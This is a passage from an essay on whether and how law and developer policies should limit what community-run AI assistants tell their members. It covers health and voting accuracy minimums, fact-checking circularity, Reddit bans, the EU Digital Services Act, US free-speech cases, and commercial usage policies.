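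A rule for public bots wouldn't affect conversation, which is probably how false claims mostly reach outsiders. Communities could also get around the rule by asking members to post the assistant's answers under their own names. If a group adds a "share" button and urges members to use it, the stricter standard could reasonably apply to the answers they share.

There is no comparable case for limiting what an assistant says in private about values. Telling members to keep the Sabbath, give up meat or oppose abortion sets back nobody's interests, so a restriction would prevent no harm. An assistant that teaches members to despise their neighbours is more worrying, but a rule against contempt in private would be vague and require the same surveillance. If a member who runs a nursery then turns away a child because of the family's religion, the law can deal with that act.

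### A minimum on health and voting

Some errors are so dangerous that they might justify requiring a minimum of accuracy even in private. Voting procedure is the easiest subject for such a rule, because the authorities that run an election also decide when and where people vote. The European Commission's guidelines recommend that large platforms direct people to official information on how to vote. A community's assistant could do the same, and this would hardly trouble anyone's conscience. Outsiders would benefit if members then told their neighbours the right voting date instead of the wrong one.

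A minimum is harder to set for health because official advice covers so much and sometimes changes. It could be limited to a few well-established dangers that can kill quickly, such as giving honey to babies or stopping insulin. It could also require the assistant to add a warning without deleting anything. A congregation's AI could still say that God heals, but it would have to mention that a person with type 1 diabetes who stops taking insulin can die within days. Galston's exception for protecting life would support this. But the rule would make a community's own assistant state something the community may reject, and a member who has learned to distrust doctors may ignore the warning.

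Parents who refuse measles vaccination harm outsiders on a much larger scale, but rules about what an assistant says may not be the best response. A state can require vaccination for school or send unvaccinated pupils home during an outbreak. These measures interfere more with families than rules on an assistant would, but they prevent infections directly and work whether parents got their views from a chatbot, a sermon or a relative. They also leave everyone free to argue against the vaccine.

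### Making an assistant present other views

Gârbacea wants personalised AI to expose people to diverse views and sometimes challenge their beliefs. A developer could program a model to please its users as much as possible while meeting a minimum level of diversity. She adds that many people would prefer not to be trapped in a filter bubble.

The evidence that outsiders would benefit if a community's AI showed its members opposing views is weak. Offering people news from the other political side on Facebook barely reduced their hostility. Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018) paid Americans to spend a month following a Twitter bot that shared posts from the opposing side. Republicans who followed a liberal bot became more conservative, while the change among Democrats was small enough to be due to chance. In another study, people were less hostile after a chatbot from their own party disagreed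 with them than after it agreed, but the difference didn't last.

A legal requirement to present opposing arguments would also burden communities. A vegan group would have to run a bot that argues for eating veal, and a mosque one that argues against Islam. Training each community's model on feedback pooled from the whole population would similarly defeat much of the community's purpose in building it. Because the benefits of requiring opposing arguments are so small, the requirement fails the proportionality test. A community could still choose to have its assistant describe opponents in terms they would recognise, which might help its neighbours more than having the assistant argue their side.

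### Who decides what is true

The most serious objection to any factual minimum is that whoever sets it may be wrong or partisan. The philosophy paper *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* describes a circular problem for designers of automatic filters. They need to know that the process that flagged a claim is reliable to know that the claim is misinformation, but they need to know that the flagged claims are misinformation to know that the process is reliable. In practice, filters mostly look for general features of misinformation, so they can block true claims that have those features and miss false ones that don't.

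Following expert consensus doesn't fully solve this. Experts may agree publicly for practical reasons while still having doubts, and a majority view may leave out good research by people who use different methods. The philosopher Peter Vickers has listed 30 scientific facts that he expects to last, including that the Sun is a star and that DNA is a double helix, but *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* points out that most political arguments are not about facts like these.

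Even advice on feeding babies has been wrong. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics told parents not to give peanuts to children at high risk of allergies until age three. In 2015 a trial with 640 high-risk babies found that eating peanut early reduced peanut allergy at age five by about 80 percent. If a regulator had included the earlier advice in a factual minimum, assistants would have had to spread it. Facebook made a different kind of mistake in February 2021, when it began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped three months later, as calls to investigate the virus's origin grew.

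Political abuse may be a greater danger than honest error. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that techniques for making AI safe are also tools for censorship, since a method that stops a model explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it discussing a massacre. They cite reports that China's internet regulator makes developers prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", as well as 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of the prompts to be refused concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A democratic government that enforced a factual minimum might need a similar list of test questions, and a later government could add to it.

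Censorship in one place can also affect models elsewhere. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models censored their answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese, because so much of the available text in that script had already passed through state censorship.

One reply is that even without a legal minimum, somebody decides what a model presents as true. Gab decides for Arya, and xAI decides for Grok. Ball and Hackemann don't want to stop work on alignment (making AI systems follow human intentions and values). They recommend independent audits, public tests for political bias and suppressed information, and competition among many models. The call for competition supports letting communities run their own AI. But Ball and Hackemann focus on governments and the largest developers, because groups that adapt existing models usually have fewer resources and less reach.

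Another reply is to share the power to decide. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* favours a network of people who pass on expert knowledge and challenge one another, with AI as one participant among many. A factual minimum could borrow from this by covering only claims that several independent bodies, such as the health agencies of different countries, agree on. Communities could appeal, and each claim could expire after two years unless the bodies renewed it.

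When the authorities are wrong, a minimum that makes assistants add information does less damage than one that bans other answers. If the rule about peanuts had only made assistants mention the official advice, a dissenting group could still have told parents why it disagreed, but under a ban parents might never have heard the argument.

These replies justify a short list better than a long one. Election dates avoid the circularity because anyone can check them with the body that sets them. The danger of honey for babies doesn't avoid it completely, but doctors have documented cases and the warning burdens parents very little. A general duty to be accurate about history, economics or medicine would give the authorities far more power, and written safeguards might not stop a government determined to abuse it.

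### What happened when Reddit banned communities

Experience with banned forums suggests what might happen if platforms excluded a community's AI. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed r/The_Donald and r/Incels after they moved from Reddit to their own websites. Both communities had fewer active users, posts and newcomers after the move. But users from r/The_Donald also showed more signs of toxicity and radicalization, a pattern the researchers didn't find for r/Incels.

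A ban can also change how people behave on the site that imposed it. After Reddit banned two hateful forums in 2015, Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017) found that many of their users stopped using Reddit, and that those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80 percent. After the later bans, however, members who also joined fringe sites became more toxic on Reddit.

If X removed Arya, fewer strangers would probably see its claims, but Gab's remaining users might become more hostile, and their neighbours and colleagues would still have to deal with them. That makes removal easier to justify for a bot that keeps spreading false claims after warnings than for one that only expresses unpopular opinions. A ban on private use would achieve much less, because a community can download a model and run it on its own computers.

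### Where European law draws the line

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess the "systemic risks" their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. A service counts as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The risks include negative effects on civic discourse and elections, and companies must consider misleading content even when it is legal. The assessment must be proportionate to how severe and likely each risk is. Companies must also protect freedom of expression, and Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* quotes an EU report's warning that "over-moderation" may also damage civic discourse.

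These duties don't apply to a congregation's assistant, which is far below the threshold, but they do apply to X, which must consider risks from how people use its service, including risks from Arya's replies. The law therefore already treats a community's public bot differently from its private one, though it puts the duty on the platform.

The European Commission announced on August 31, 2026 that it had classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which gives OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the extra duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, attribute the classification to the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function each month. It is unclear whether the duties also cover answers that ChatGPT gives without searching the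 web, but OpenAI might have to assess those answers if they come from what the law calls a "related system".

The EU's separate AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their systems and, for the most powerful models, to test them. But Kuenzler and Schmid (2025) argue in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* that lawmakers designed neither act to address the possibility that language models might change people's worldviews or votes.

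National laws also restrict particular claims. Germany makes it a crime to deny the Holocaust publicly or at a meeting in a way likely to disturb the peace, but not in a private conversation. Somebody could therefore be prosecuted there for using a bot to post such a denial on X.

### Protection for false speech in the United States

American law protects many false statements that cause no specific injury. In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he had received the Medal of Honor. A federal law made such lies a crime, but the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down by six votes to three in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012).

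Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, held that false statements have no general exemption from First Amendment protection. The government had to show a direct causal link between the restriction and the injury it was meant to prevent. It had no evidence that lies like Alvarez's lowered the public's opinion of the medal, and it couldn't show why exposing him as a liar wouldn't be enough. An online list of real recipients would have restricted speech less. Kennedy objected that the law covered even "personal, whispered conversations within a home", and that a government with this power could punish false statements about other subjects too. Perjury, fraud and defamation remain punishable because they cause particular kinds of harm.

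Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, agreed with the result but applied a less strict test, which he said the Court sometimes calls proportionality. He was willing to allow narrower laws against some lies, but warned that punishing false claims about religion, history or the social sciences could also suppress true ones. In 2013 Congress passed a new law that covers only people who lie about medals to gain money or another tangible benefit.

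Courts haven't settled how far these protections extend to what a chatbot writes. If they do cover it, a law requiring communities' assistants to be accurate about history would almost certainly fail. A narrow rule on voting might survive, since the Supreme Court said in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that states may ban messages intended to mislead people about voting procedures. A rule requiring health warnings would be less likely to survive. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court held that California probably violated the First Amendment by making licensed pregnancy centres that opposed abortion post a notice about state-funded abortions.

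The federal government has more freedom when it decides what to buy. President Trump's July 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It doesn't restrict what Gab or a congregation may build for its members. Brookings notes that the order lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among its examples of ideological bias. Researchers have studied both, and disagreements about them are partly factual. Treating them as ideology shows how easily an official standard of neutrality can favor one side.

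### What AI companies let communities change

Communities that build on a commercial model also have to follow the developer's rules. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lets *operators* (the businesses and groups that build products on Claude) change its name and personality and limit the subjects it discusses. Claude normally gives balanced information on contested political questions, but an operator can turn this off, for example to produce one-sided arguments for debate practice. Operators may not use Claude to deceive users in ways that damage the users' interests, and they can't stop it from giving basic safety information when someone's life is at risk.

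OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid political campaigning, election interference and attempts to discourage people from voting. They also forbid tailored medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved. A Catholic or vegan group can therefore adapt either company's model to its own outlook, but has less freedom to shape the model's answers about medicine and voting.

These policies can take effect faster than a law, and a community that dislikes them can choose another supplier. But the companies write and enforce the rules themselves, so the question of who decides what is true applies to them as well. The licence of a downloadable model may also forbid disinformation, but the developer can't see the answers church members get from a copy running on the church's own server.
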